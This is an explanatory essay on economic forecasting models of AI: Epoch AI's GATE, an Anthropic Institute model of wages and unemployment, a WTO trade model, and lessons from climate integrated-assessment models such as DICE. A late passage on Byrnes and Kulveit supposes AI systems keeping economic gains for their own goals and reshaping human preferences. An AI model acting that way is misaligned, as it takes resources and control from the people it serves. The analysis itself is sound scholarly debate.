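The model measures AI's resources as effective compute, which is the computing power of all the chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Each year the stock changes like this:

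**change in effective compute = gain from better software − 30% of the stock + new chips × software efficiency**

The 30% is for chips that fail or become obsolete. Better software improves every chip already installed, while better hardware designs improve only new ones.

Spending on research improves both, with diminishing returns. With the default settings, the equation for software is:

**growth rate of software efficiency = constant × efficiency^(−0.32) × (research spending)^0.14**

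Software efficiency starts out growing at 70% a year. Once software is ten times better, the same spending produces less than half that growth, and restoring the original rate would take about 190 times the spending. After a tenfold improvement in hardware, researchers would need only about 3.5 times the original budget to maintain the original rate of progress. Both kinds of progress also slow as they approach a ceiling.

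Buying chips faster makes each one more expensive. If *x* is the computing power added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, then by default:

**average cost of new compute / its ordinary price = ((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / 8x**

Other capital, such as buildings and machines, has a much milder adjustment cost:

| Added in a year, as a share of the stock | Cost of compute, relative to its ordinary price | Cost of other capital, relative to its ordinary price |
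|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.0 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 3.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 1.5 times |
| 200% | 39 times | 2 times |

In the model, each dollar buys much less compute as spending rises. Yearly spending on compute starts at $200 billion, and with the model's starting values, spending 125 times as much would add only about four times as much computing power.

### From compute to automated tasks and output

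The planner of this economy divides effective compute between training AI and running it. The size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. AI can also do harder tasks if it runs for longer on each one. By default, running AI with 100 times as much compute can replace a tenfold increase in training compute, up to a limit.

At the start, AI does 10% of all tasks. That share begins to rise when effective training compute, which includes the boost from running AI for longer, reaches about 10^30.6 calculations. Each further tenfold increase automates about another 15% of tasks, until AI can do all of them at 10^36.5. The largest training run at the start used about 5 × 10^25 calculations. With the maximum boost from running AI for longer, a training run about 230 times larger would be enough to begin automating new tasks.

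"Digital workers" run on the compute that training doesn't use. Doing one person's work for a year takes 10^15 calculations for the easiest task and 10^24 for the hardest. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 3 × 10^22 calculations a year, so it could replace roughly 1,000 people at a task of medium difficulty. At the hardest task, it would take about 33 chips to replace one person.

Human and digital workers add together within each task. A formula with an elasticity of substitution then combines all the tasks into one quantity of labour, and the last step gives output:

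**output = constant × labour^0.65 × capital^0.35**

The default elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks is about 0.6, so the tasks are complements. Users can also add land or natural resources, which the default run leaves out.

Suppose AI goes from doing 10% of tasks to doing 30%, and can do those tasks in unlimited quantities. If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, output rises by 51% before anyone invests in more capital. If they stay idle, it rises by 29%. If the 51% rise happens over two years, output grows by 23% a year. So growth can be fast if AI quickly takes over a moderate share of jobs, even if it doesn't do most of them.

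The imaginary planner divides output between consumption and investment in chips, hardware research, software research and other capital. She tries to maximise the value of everyone's consumption over time, counting consumption a year from now as worth about 5% less than consumption today. Automation raises output, which leaves more to invest, and that investment leads to more automation.

These are some of the settings that matter most:

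| Setting | Default | Range offered to users |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute to train AI that can do every task | 10^36.5 | 10^33 to 10^41 |
| Tasks automated at the start | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| σ between tasks | 0.61 | 0.17 to 0.83 |
| Best possible software, relative to 2025 | 10,000 times | 50 to 100 million times |
| Exponent in the compute adjustment cost | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Yearly discount on future consumption | 5% | 3% to 7% |

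The first range spans a factor of 100 million because it comes mainly from comparisons with the human brain and evolution. The paper's text and tables also differ on a few defaults. For example, the software ceiling is 100,000 times in the text.

### What GATE predicted

Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), reported that investment in compute could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time, and that growth during automation would be 2 to 20 times the usual 3% a year. In the default run, which Epoch AI described in more detail in June 2025, world output grows by 23% in 2027, and the optimal investment in AI for 2025 alone is $25 trillion, or 24% of world output.

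The investment figure was far too high. The five biggest cloud and technology companies invested $381 billion in 2025, about a sixty-fifth of that figure. World output grew by a little over 3% that year, according to the International Monetary Fund. The 23% figure can't be checked until 2027 is over, but Epoch AI itself called it extremely unlikely.

The planner invests so much because full automation would be so valuable. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. If spending $25 trillion brought full automation forward by a year, the extra output could quickly repay it, even after the steep adjustment costs. The planner also knows exactly how much compute automation requires, receives all the benefits, and can redirect a quarter of world output without having to convince lenders.

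Epoch AI built three optional additions to make the model's predictions more conservative. In one, the planner sees only a fraction of the benefit of research, as a company does when competitors copy its discoveries. In another, the planner is unsure whether AI will ever do more than 30% of tasks. The third stops displaced workers from taking up other tasks.

| | Default run | With the additions |
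|---|---|---|
| AI investment at the start, share of world output | 24% | about 15% (research and uncertainty only) |
| Yearly growth | above 20% when AI can do 30% of tasks | 12% when AI can do 40% (all three) |

Growth of 12% would match the best years of the fastest-growing East Asian economies, and growth still becomes explosive near full automation. But the additions do little to close the gap in investment. Accounting for benefits that companies can't capture hardly changes the investment figure, and even with uncertainty added, it is still around 40 times what those five companies spent.

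### The reviews and Epoch's answer

Ben Golub, an economist, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the model at length for Epoch AI. One published review praised its treatment of hardware and software but questioned the fixed σ, because an AI that makes experienced staff more valuable today might later supervise or replace them, and that change could alter the model's main results. The review also doubted that private companies invest too little in AI research, since they don't bear all of the harm it could cause.

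Other critics disagree about whether the model is too aggressive or too conservative. Sceptics told Epoch AI that it leaves out slow adoption, the robots needed for physical work and the market power of AI companies. Some AI researchers thought it too conservative, because AI in the model can't set off an intelligence explosion through software alone. The model also holds other technology fixed, so AI can't speed up progress in medicine or materials science.

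In reply, Epoch AI accepted that the model is probably wrong in important ways but argued that its main result holds under many changes to the model. It said that high confidence is hard to justify, whether that explosive growth is coming or that it is impossible. It also took the $25 trillion figure as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though it couldn't identify the main reason for the gap between that figure and actual investment. A gap that large is at least as good a reason to doubt the model. Investors may know about obstacles that the equations omit, and omitting them would also make the model predict growth that is too fast.

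Epoch AI says in its user guide that the model's results depend on its assumptions and aren't Epoch AI's own forecasts. It recommends using the model to study the general shape of automation. The software can also fail to find the planner's best choice, so users who get a surprising result should change the settings slightly and check whether the result holds.

### The Anthropic Institute model

Korinek and colleagues built a model of the US economy up to 2030 that tracks what happens to workers. People or capital can do each task, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5. AI can either help a worker do a task or do the task alone, in which case the pay for that task goes to the owners of capital.

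The model divides the workforce into two groups. Cognitive workers, such as managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers, hold 62% of jobs, and AI can perform tasks only in these jobs. The other group is everyone else, from electricians to cooks. A displaced cognitive worker has to search for a new job, and finds it harder to get one in the other group than in her own. Cognitive workers' wages also fall slowly, each year closing half the remaining gap to the level that would employ everyone. Until wages reach that level, employers lay people off.

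Capital is neither fixed nor unlimited. The model assumes that owners supply 3% more of it for every 1% rise in the rent it earns. The three scenarios use different assumptions about AI in 2030:

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
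| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each one automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The model then gives these results for the start of 2030. The changes in GDP and wages are relative to a path without AI, on which GDP grows by 2% a year:

| Result | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
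| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, everyone | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers earn slightly less than they did in mid-2026, while electricians and cooks earn a third more than they would have without AI. Wages in those jobs rise because their tasks now limit how much the economy can produce. Few displaced office workers manage to become electricians in this scenario. If switching were easy, they would hold down electricians' wages.

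All workers together earn only 0.5% more than they would without AI, because their share of income falls by a quarter while total income rises by a third. Nearly all of the gain goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher. A transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. The model can't show whether a government would make that transfer.

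Most of the rise in GDP comes from investment. In the extreme scenario, AI raises total factor productivity by 13%, which is about what we get by multiplying the share of costs that AI affects by the saving on those costs. But AI also makes capital more profitable, so owners supply 56% more of it, and GDP rises by 32%. In the feedback formula, f is about 0.6 in this scenario and close to that in the other two, so a forecast that held capital fixed would miss more than half of the effect in all three.

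### If capital is harder to get

The average wage depends heavily on how much new capital owners supply. The link is roughly:

**change in average wage = share of work done with AI × gain on that work − ⅔ × rise in the rent on capital**

Gains here are in logarithms, so the substantial scenario's 57% counts as 45%. Multiplying it by 12% of work gives 5.4%. If wages were the only thing to change, workers would receive all of it. But automation increases the demand for machines, and their rent rises by about 4.6%. That takes away 3.1 points, leaving a wage rise of about 2.3%. (The full model gives 2.1%.)

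Suppose owners supply only 1% more capital for each 1% rise in rent, instead of 3%, while AI's abilities and use stay the same. Firms compete harder for scarce machines, and the rent rises by almost 10%. Two-thirds of that increase is more than the 5.4% gain, so wages fall. The capital stock grows by 9% instead of 14%, and GDP by 6.4% instead of 8.3%.

| Extra capital for each 1% rise in rent | GDP, substantial | Average wage, substantial | GDP, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
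|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +6.4% | −1.6% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3% | +8.3% | +2.1% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6% | +9.1% | +3.7% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| No limit | +10.0% | +5.6% | +43.3% | +30.1% |

In the extreme scenario, this assumption alone changes the effect on the average wage from a 9% loss to a 30% gain. GDP rises in every row, so a forecaster could be right about AI and the direction of growth but wrong about whether the average worker gains.

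Korinek and colleagues chose 3%, half of a published long-run estimate. They acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would provide less than this. They think 3% is reasonable because AI mostly needs computers, which companies finance on world markets and build in a year or two. That is true of data centres, but a new advanced chip factory takes four or five years to build. If chips are the scarce part, the true figure for 2030 could be nearer 1%.

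Wages do even worse if AI replaces many workers without cutting costs much. Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's automation, slow job search and lack of new tasks, and set the supply of capital at 1%. GDP rises by 7.2%, but restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84% of that gain.

How quickly wages adjust matters a great deal for cognitive workers but less for GDP. In the extreme scenario, if wages are fully flexible, cognitive workers' unemployment stays at 2.6% but their pay falls by 42%. If wages hardly adjust, their pay ends up 3% higher than it would have been without AI, but 24% of them are out of work. A forecast that covers only wages or only unemployment could therefore make the shock look harmless.

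### What the two models share

In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of all work and GDP grows by 15% a year. In GATE, growth exceeds 20% when AI can do 30% of tasks. The comparison is rough because the models cover different economies and define automation differently. But their estimates of what a given amount of automation would do are fairly close, mainly because both models treat tasks as complements and let investment respond. Their estimates of how soon that automation will arrive differ more.

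*GATE* tries to derive this from investment and compute. Korinek and colleagues let the user set it, so the 32% rise in GDP doesn't add any chips for training AI. Their model does let a richer country spend more on research, but the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030. They expect this to be an underestimate, because the model leaves out some of the ways automation and research strengthen each other.

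They also asked 10,980 American adults in August 2026 what they expected AI to do, and ran the answers through the model. The median result for GDP was 8.6% above the path without AI, close to the substantial scenario. Opinions varied widely, and about 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it.

We can't yet use economic data to tell the three scenarios apart. They all start from mid-2026, when AI could affect about 14% of work and people used it for 1.4%, and almost all the differences between them appear after 2027.

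### Effects through trade

*GATE* treats the world as one economy, and Korinek and colleagues model one country. A multi-country computable general-equilibrium model instead gives each country its own industries, workers and consumers, then finds the prices at which supply equals demand in every market. It can show who gains when AI improves one country's exports.

Suppose one country produces only software and another only coffee, and people in both want the two in equal amounts. AI then raises software output by 50% and does nothing for coffee. The result depends on σ between the two products:

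| σ | Living standards in the software country | Living standards in the coffee country |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4% | +44% |
| 1 | +22% | +22% |
| 2 | +36% | +11% |

Extra software lowers the price of software, which passes some of the gain to the coffee growers. A forecaster who held prices fixed would miss this and assign the whole gain to the software country. When σ is 0.5, the price falls so far that the country with AI ends up poorer. Such a loss is unlikely in practice because real countries make many products and use most of them at home, but price changes still pass some of the gain to their trading partners.

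The World Trade Organization (WTO)'s *World Trade Report 2025* uses a model with many countries and industries, in which AI raises productivity and lowers trade costs, for instance by making translation and customs paperwork cheaper. In the model, trade in 2040 is 34–37% higher than it would be without AI, and world GDP is 12–13% higher. This adds about 0.8 percentage points a year to GDP growth, far less than in GATE.

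If poorer countries stay behind in technology, incomes rise by 14% in high-income countries, 11% in middle-income countries and 8% in low-income ones. If the poorer countries halve their gap in digital infrastructure and adopt AI more widely, incomes rise by 14% in middle-income countries and 15% in low-income ones. Trade therefore spreads some of the benefit, but domestic use of AI matters a lot. Even the 8% gain includes some domestic use, so trade alone would deliver less.

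### Which responses the models include

The table compares the three models. "Set in advance" means users choose a path and nothing else in the model can change it. In all three, people can shift their spending from one thing to another, but lost wages can't cause a slump in total demand.

| Response | *GATE* | Korinek and colleagues | WTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute supply | Yes, with steep adjustment costs | Only as part of capital in general | No, AI's gains are set in advance |
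| Energy | Only a distant limit on heat | No | As an ordinary good with a price |
| Saving | Yes, the planner chooses it | Only through the supply of capital | Yes, in each country |
| Wages | No | Yes, for two groups, with unemployment | Yes, in each country |
| Consumer demand | Shifts between tasks | Shifts between tasks | Shifts between goods and countries |
| Research | Chips and software only | Ideas in general, while AI's progress is set in advance | No |
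| Defence against misuse | No | No | No |
| Policy | Users can add taxes or limits | No | Set in advance |
| Catastrophe | No | No | No |

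## Where general-equilibrium and integrated-assessment models fail

Climate economists have built integrated assessment models since about 1990, and they still disagree about whether anyone should rely on the results. Much of that dispute applies to economic models of AI too.

### How DICE joins climate to growth

The economist William Nordhaus built the best-known integrated-assessment model, DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy). *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus 2023) describes a recent version.

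Workers, capital and technology produce output, and output produces greenhouse gases. The gases accumulate and warm the planet, and the warming then reduces output:

**net output = output before climate effects × (1 − damage) × (1 − cost of cutting emissions)**

**damage = 0.003467 × (warming in °C)²**

In one integrated-assessment model, 3°C of warming costs 3.1% of output. An imaginary planner chooses consumption, investment and emissions cuts in each period, cutting emissions until a further cut would cost more than the damage it prevents. Ending all emissions at once in 2020 would have cost 11% of that year's output. By 2100, warming since pre-industrial times reaches 2.7°C on the planner's path, compared with 3.8°C under current policies.

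Governments mostly want one number from such a model, the social cost of carbon, which is the dollar value of the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. On the planner's path, it was $53 in 2020.

### Pindyck's objection

In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), the MIT economist Robert Pindyck called integrated-assessment models "close to useless" for analysing policy, mainly because their builders choose the most important inputs freely.

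One of those inputs is the shape of the damage function. DICE squares the temperature, but Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, points out that someone who expects damage to rise faster could cube it instead, and that neither theory nor data can settle the matter. The table sets the two versions equal at 3°C:

| Warming | Output lost, squared version | Output lost, cubed version |
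|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2°C | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| 3°C | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 4°C | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| 6°C | 12.5% | 25.0% |

The versions are close at low levels of warming, where economists have some evidence, but they diverge widely at high levels, where there is almost no evidence. Barrage and Nordhaus put a "warning label" on using the equation for large temperature increases, because they fitted it to estimates for 1–4°C.

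The discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one, matters even more. A dollar of damage a century from now counts as less than one cent today at a rate of 5% a year, and as 37 cents at 1%. In DICE, the social cost of carbon is $33 at 5% and $429 at 1%. Nordhaus once estimated it at about $11 and the British economist Nicholas Stern at over $200, and Pindyck attributes most of the difference to their discount rates. Nordhaus based his rate on market returns, while Stern used a lower one because he thought it unethical to count future generations for less.

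Climate feedbacks, in which warming causes changes that warm the planet further, add more uncertainty. Climate scientists describe the total effect with the same formula as for economic feedbacks, direct effect / (1 − f). Feedbacks multiply the direct warming by 3.6 if f is 0.72, by 5 if it is 0.80, and by 8.3 if it is 0.88. Small errors in f therefore mean that extreme warming can't be ruled out, and the damage function is least reliable for extreme warming. Yet Pindyck argues that the chance of a catastrophe is the main reason for a strict climate policy.

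Modellers often respond to such doubts by giving each uncertain parameter a probability distribution and running the model thousands of times with random draws. Pindyck thinks this achieves nothing if the equation itself is a guess, and may even do harm because a large computer model looks scientific. His example is the "Limits to Growth" models of the early 1970s, which predicted that the world would run out of resources and grow poor. They left out the higher prices that would lead people to use less and find substitutes.

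Nordhaus was one of the first to attack those models. *Bill Nordhaus (1941-2026)* (Decker, 2026) reports that he complained in 1973 that Jay Forrester's world model used no data and implied that doubling the number of mines and forges would quadruple iron output. Forty years later, Pindyck argued that the damage function in Nordhaus's own model had no data behind it.

### The defence

Governments have to put some value on emissions, and without a model they will use something worse. *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Metcalf and Stock, 2017) gives an example. When the US transport safety agency set fuel rules in 2006, it judged the damage from carbon dioxide too uncertain to count, in effect valuing it at zero. A court ruled in 2008 that the value was "certainly not zero". The agency then averaged an estimate of $14 a ton with zero and proposed $7.

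When the government used three published models to estimate the social cost of carbon, anyone could see and dispute their assumptions. Its central estimate for 2020 rose from $26 a ton in the 2010 report to $42 in the 2016 report, partly because modellers improved the damage functions and added sea-level rise. *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy* (Metcalf and Stock, 2015) compared the models with five alternatives, including an expert panel, and found that each alternative failed several tests of a good method.

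Pindyck prefers to rely on expert opinion. He illustrates this with a hypothetical 20% chance of losing 10% of GDP in 50 years, a 10% chance of losing 30% and a 5% chance of losing 50%. The expected loss is 7.5% of GDP, and a third of that comes from the least likely outcome. This approach is simple and focuses on catastrophe, but the result still depends on the discount rate. Discounted to today, the expected loss is 1.7% of that year's GDP at a rate of 3% and 4.6% at a rate of 1%.

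The two sides are partly talking about different uses of the models. DICE is useful for showing that the discount rate changes the answer thirteenfold, but it doesn't show which rate is right.

### What carries over to AI

The objection to arbitrary functions applies to AI models at least as strongly as to climate models. Nobody has observed an economy in which AI does half the work, or one under 6°C of warming. *GATE* lets users choose the computing power needed for full automation from an enormous range, so a forecast of 23% growth in a particular year is far more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies. A software loop with a feedback factor f close to 1 has the same problem as climate feedbacks, because a small error in f produces a large error in the result.

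The discount rate matters much less for most AI forecasts, because they cover years instead of centuries. A dollar received five years from now is worth 78 cents today at a 5% discount rate and 95 cents at 1%. The rate still matters a great deal in deciding how much growth to give up for a better chance of long-run survival.

AI modellers also have the advantage of finding out sooner when they are wrong, whereas climate modellers wait decades. Within a year, it was clear that *GATE*'s investment figure for 2025 was far too high. The 1992 version of DICE projected warming of 1.17°C by 2015, and the current version's figure is 1.15°C. But Barrage and Nordhaus call the record of the output projections "a complete disaster". The 1992 projection for world output in 2100 was about a seventh of the present one. Much of the gap comes from a change in how economists compare countries' output, and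 the rest from the pessimism about growth that was common when Nordhaus built the model. DICE's economic projections were thus much worse than its physical ones, which isn't encouraging for models of AI, since they are mostly economic.

### Parameters from a different economy

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that forecasters can't use past behaviour to predict the effect of a new policy, because people will change their behaviour in response to it. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

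After AEP Ohio introduced fees for data centres, requests fell from 30 GW to 13 GW, and developers signed contracts for 5.6 GW. Suppose the same 5.6 GW would have gone ahead under the old rules. A careful forecaster would have learned that 19% of requests (5.6 of 30 GW) turn into real demand. Applying that rate to the new requests gives 2.4 GW, less than half the 5.6 GW that developers contracted, because the fees had already removed most of the speculative requests.

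New technology can also change parameters that a model holds fixed. Jones and Tonetti base their elasticity of substitution (σ = 0.3) on evidence from machines that could do only some of the work, and AI may change that elasticity.

Lucas's followers tried to address his critique by building models from things that policy doesn't change, chiefly people's preferences and the available technology. This helps predict the effects of a new tax, but transformative AI changes the technology directly.

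### More than one equilibrium

Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that, under certain conditions, at least one set of prices makes supply equal demand in every market. In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu showed that the theory guarantees little more. A price change makes some people richer and others poorer, so even if everyone is rational, their total demand can respond in almost any way. There may be several equilibria, and prices may not settle at any of them.

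A standard textbook example, recast for AI, has three equilibria. Workers start with 2 units of labour and 0.77 units of compute, and AI owners start with the reverse. Each group mainly wants to keep the good it starts with more of, but needs about one unit of the other at almost any price.

| Price of labour, in compute | Labour that workers sell | Compute that workers end up with | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
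| 2 | 0.15 | 1.08 | yes |
| 1 | 0.23 | 1.00 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.93 | yes |

When wages are high, workers can sell little labour and still buy the compute they need, and the small supply keeps wages high. When wages are low, they have to sell more, which keeps wages low. Wages can therefore differ fourfold between equilibria with the same technology and the same people, and a small push away from the middle equilibrium sends the economy to one of the others. A forecaster whose software stops after finding one equilibrium would miss the others.

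Economists can rule this out by assuming that products are good substitutes, so that demand for each one rises when another becomes more expensive. But the weak-links account of AI assumes that tasks are complements. Economists can also assume that one planner owns everything, as in DICE and *GATE*, but such a model can't show how workers and owners divide the gains.

This doesn't prove that the real economy has several equilibria. In Banerjee and Wang's model, the region has two possible futures only if wages don't respond strongly. Anyone using a model with several groups and low σ should at least start the search from different prices to see whether the answer changes.

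### When the shock outruns the adjustment

An equilibrium describes where the economy would settle if the shock stopped. AI may not stop for long enough. Suppose wages close a fraction *k* of the gap to their equilibrium level each year, while the equilibrium itself keeps moving. The wage then trails behind by:

**lasting gap = yearly change in the equilibrium wage × (1 − k) / k**

Korinek and colleagues assume that wages for cognitive work close half the gap between their actual and equilibrium levels each year. If the equilibrium wage falls by 1 percentage point a year, the actual wage stays 1 point too high, which hardly matters. If it falls by 10 points a year, the actual wage stays 10 points too high, and employers keep laying people off. If wages close only a fifth of the gap each year, the same 10-point annual fall produces a 40-point gap. If AI speeds up, the gap keeps growing, and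 the equilibrium wage is then a poor guide to what people earn in any particular year.

### Responses that people don't foresee

Some adjustments are slow because people don't see them coming. Angeletos and Lian (2017) argue in *Dampening General Equilibrium* that standard models exaggerate equilibrium effects by ignoring this. These models usually assume that everyone knows about a shock, knows that everyone else knows, and works out what they will all do. Angeletos and Lian instead model people who trade in separate marketplaces and can't see what happens in the others. Each person responds fully to the change in her own market but has to guess how everyone else will respond.

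In the terms of the feedback formula, a simple version multiplies f by the share of other people's response that the average person foresees:

| f | Total effect if people foresee everything | If they foresee half | If they foresee nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 | 1 |

The last column gives the partial-equilibrium answer. In the bottom row, that answer (1) is much closer to the half-foresight result (1.8) than the general-equilibrium answer (10) is. In the two dampening rows, the general-equilibrium answer is closer. The case for a partial-equilibrium forecast is therefore strongest when f is large and positive, or when people foresee very little.

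Suppose a better AI model would lead every cloud company to build 30% more data centres if its rivals built none, and that f is −1 because rivals' data centres make computing cheaper. Companies that foresee all of one another's plans build 15% more. Those that foresee half build 20% more, and those that foresee none build the full 30% and then earn less than they expected. When responses amplify each other, limited foresight makes the initial response smaller instead. Households that don't expect layoffs to spread won't cut their spending in advance, so the early part of a slump is milder than a full model would predict.

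As people learn what has happened in other markets, the effect approaches its full size. The partial-equilibrium answer is therefore a short-run forecast. During that short run, studies that compare exposed workers with unexposed ones also come closer to the economy-wide effect, because the wider responses they miss are still weak.

This result applies only to responses that depend on expectations. A company that can't get a transformer is delayed whether or not it foresaw the shortage. Angeletos and Lian also work with an abstract economy and don't estimate how much people foresee. In some other theories of limited reasoning, each person expects the others to overreact, which gives the opposite result for dampening responses. In Bastianello and Fontanier's model of share markets, overlooking other people's responses strengthens an amplifying effect, because traders can see the price and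 misread it.

### Institutions, conflict and catastrophe

In DICE, a planner can make every country take part and pay the same carbon price. Barrage and Nordhaus call such assumptions "optimistic in the extreme". Metcalf and Stock know of no climate model in which policymakers react to climate damage. Modellers choose the policy beforehand, as a scenario.

Economic models of AI have the same gap. The Anthropic Institute model gives the size of the transfer that would compensate cognitive workers, but whether a government makes that transfer depends on who has political power once owners of capital are much richer.

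The risk of conflict or catastrophe can outweigh AI's expected economic gains. In the model's modest scenario, AI raises GDP by 1.6%, but the expected gain disappears if there is a 3% chance that a war, cyberattack or other disaster cuts output to half of what it would have been without AI. The break-even chance is 14% in the substantial scenario and 39% in the extreme one. These figures are not forecasts, but they show how much a small gain depends on the assumption that nothing goes badly wrong. This calculation doesn't cover extinction, which economists study using the models of long-run survival described earlier.

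### Is AI capital?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the problem starts with economists' vocabulary. Economists divide inputs into labour and capital, and tend to classify AI as capital, like tractors and injection-moulding machines. Byrnes is concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could found and run a company, learn new skills and operate robots on its own. Such an AI would resemble workers much more than tractors.

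Byrnes also argues that the market for AGI couldn't reach an equilibrium. Adding people to an economy doesn't make their labor worthless, because they find new things to do, while a product gets cheaper to build as more units are made, because manufacturers learn. AGI would have both properties, so each increase in its supply would make the next more profitable.

Suppose an AI worker produces $50,000 a year and costs $40,000, and each doubling of the number of AI workers cuts the cost of each by 20%. If each doubling also cuts output per worker by 10%, then after three doublings an AI worker produces about $36,000 and costs about $20,000, and the expansion speeds up. If each doubling instead cuts output per worker by 30%, the profit disappears before the second doubling is complete. The argument therefore depends on elasticities, in particular on how soon chips, energy or land run short.

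Economists can fairly reply that supply can equal demand every day even in an economy that is growing explosively, and Trammell and Korinek's review covers growth models in which this happens. Not all economists classify AI as capital, either. Tyler Cowen, whom Byrnes criticises, has described AI as an increase partly in labour, partly in capital and partly in productivity. *GATE* adds digital workers to human ones.

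A harder objection to answer concerns power. Economics courses teach that trade is better than isolation, but Byrnes points out that for someone strong enough, killing people and taking their property may pay better than either. Jan Kulveit, also an AI safety researcher, makes the argument more general. In Kulveit's view the mathematics in economic papers is usually right, and the conclusions depend on assumptions so familiar that nobody states them:

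- **Property rights** hold because a state enforces them. A model in which people live on the income from their shares assumes that some government can still protect those shares from owners of much more capable AI.
- **Human control** means that people decide what AI's income buys. In the extreme scenario of the Anthropic Institute model, nearly all of the gain goes to owners of capital. If AI systems kept that gain and spent it on their own goals, GDP would be just as high, but people's income would hardly change.
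- **Stable preferences** let economists judge whether people are better off. Kulveit compares people among far more capable AIs to a five-year-old among adults, who can change what the child wants. If AI can change what people want, giving them what they want is no longer good evidence that they have gained.

Kulveit adds that if an analysis rests on ten such assumptions, each 60% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6%. This calculation is correct only if the assumptions are independent, and they aren't. For example, a government that kept control of AI would probably protect property too.

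Some economists say they disagree with Byrnes and Kulveit about what AI will be able to do, not about economics. That explains only part of the disagreement, because the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected only modest growth even if AI surpasses people at most tasks. Other economists reply that without data on such a world, any model of it is speculation. A few have tried anyway. Restrepo has modelled wages when AI can do all valuable work, Jones has weighed growth against extinction, and in June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart of future living standards in which one line ended in human extinction.

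Kulveit doesn't object to narrow models. A model of wages that assumes secure property rights is useful to someone who knows it makes that assumption. The harm comes when a summary omits the assumption and presents the result as a forecast.

### Remedies

Modelers should report a range of results. Robert Pindyck recommends changing the key parameters one at a time and showing what happens, which readers can follow more easily than thousands of random runs (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Robert Pindyck on climate change models*, 2018). The range matters most when it includes zero, as it does for average wages in the Anthropic Institute model once the supply of capital varies.

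**Sensitivity tests should vary a model's structure as well as its parameters.** In the earlier economy of office work and care, if workers can change jobs, making office work ten times cheaper raises output to between 2.1 and 3.2 times its original level for σ from 0.3 to 1. If workers can't change jobs, the low end falls to 1.3 times, which the first model doesn't produce for any value of σ.

When several structures remain plausible, a government can look for policies that work tolerably in all of them. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) covers this approach, called *robust decision making*, among others. Take-or-pay contracts for data centres are a good example because they work whether or not the demand arrives.

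**Add one response at a time.** A reader can then see which response does the work. For the extreme scenario of the Anthropic Institute model, the steps might look like this:

| What the forecast includes | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Higher productivity, with capital fixed | +13% |
| Some new capital (1% more for each 1% rise in its rent) | +21% |
| More new capital (3% for each 1%) | +32% |
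| The same, with a one-in-ten chance that disaster halves output | +24% on average |

The forecaster has to keep going after reaching a number they like, because someone who stopped at the third row would have included the main amplifying response but none of the dangers.

**Modellers can name what they leave out and say which way it would change the result.** In DICE, 0.5 percentage points of the 3.1% damage at 3°C are a guess about harms that nobody has measured reliably, but readers can see the figure and replace it with their own. Barrage and Nordhaus also list what they couldn't model, such as incomplete participation by countries, which they know would make climate policy less effective, but not by how much. An AI forecaster who can't put a number on conflict or the loss of human control can still state that both would lower the benefit to people, even if GDP kept rising.
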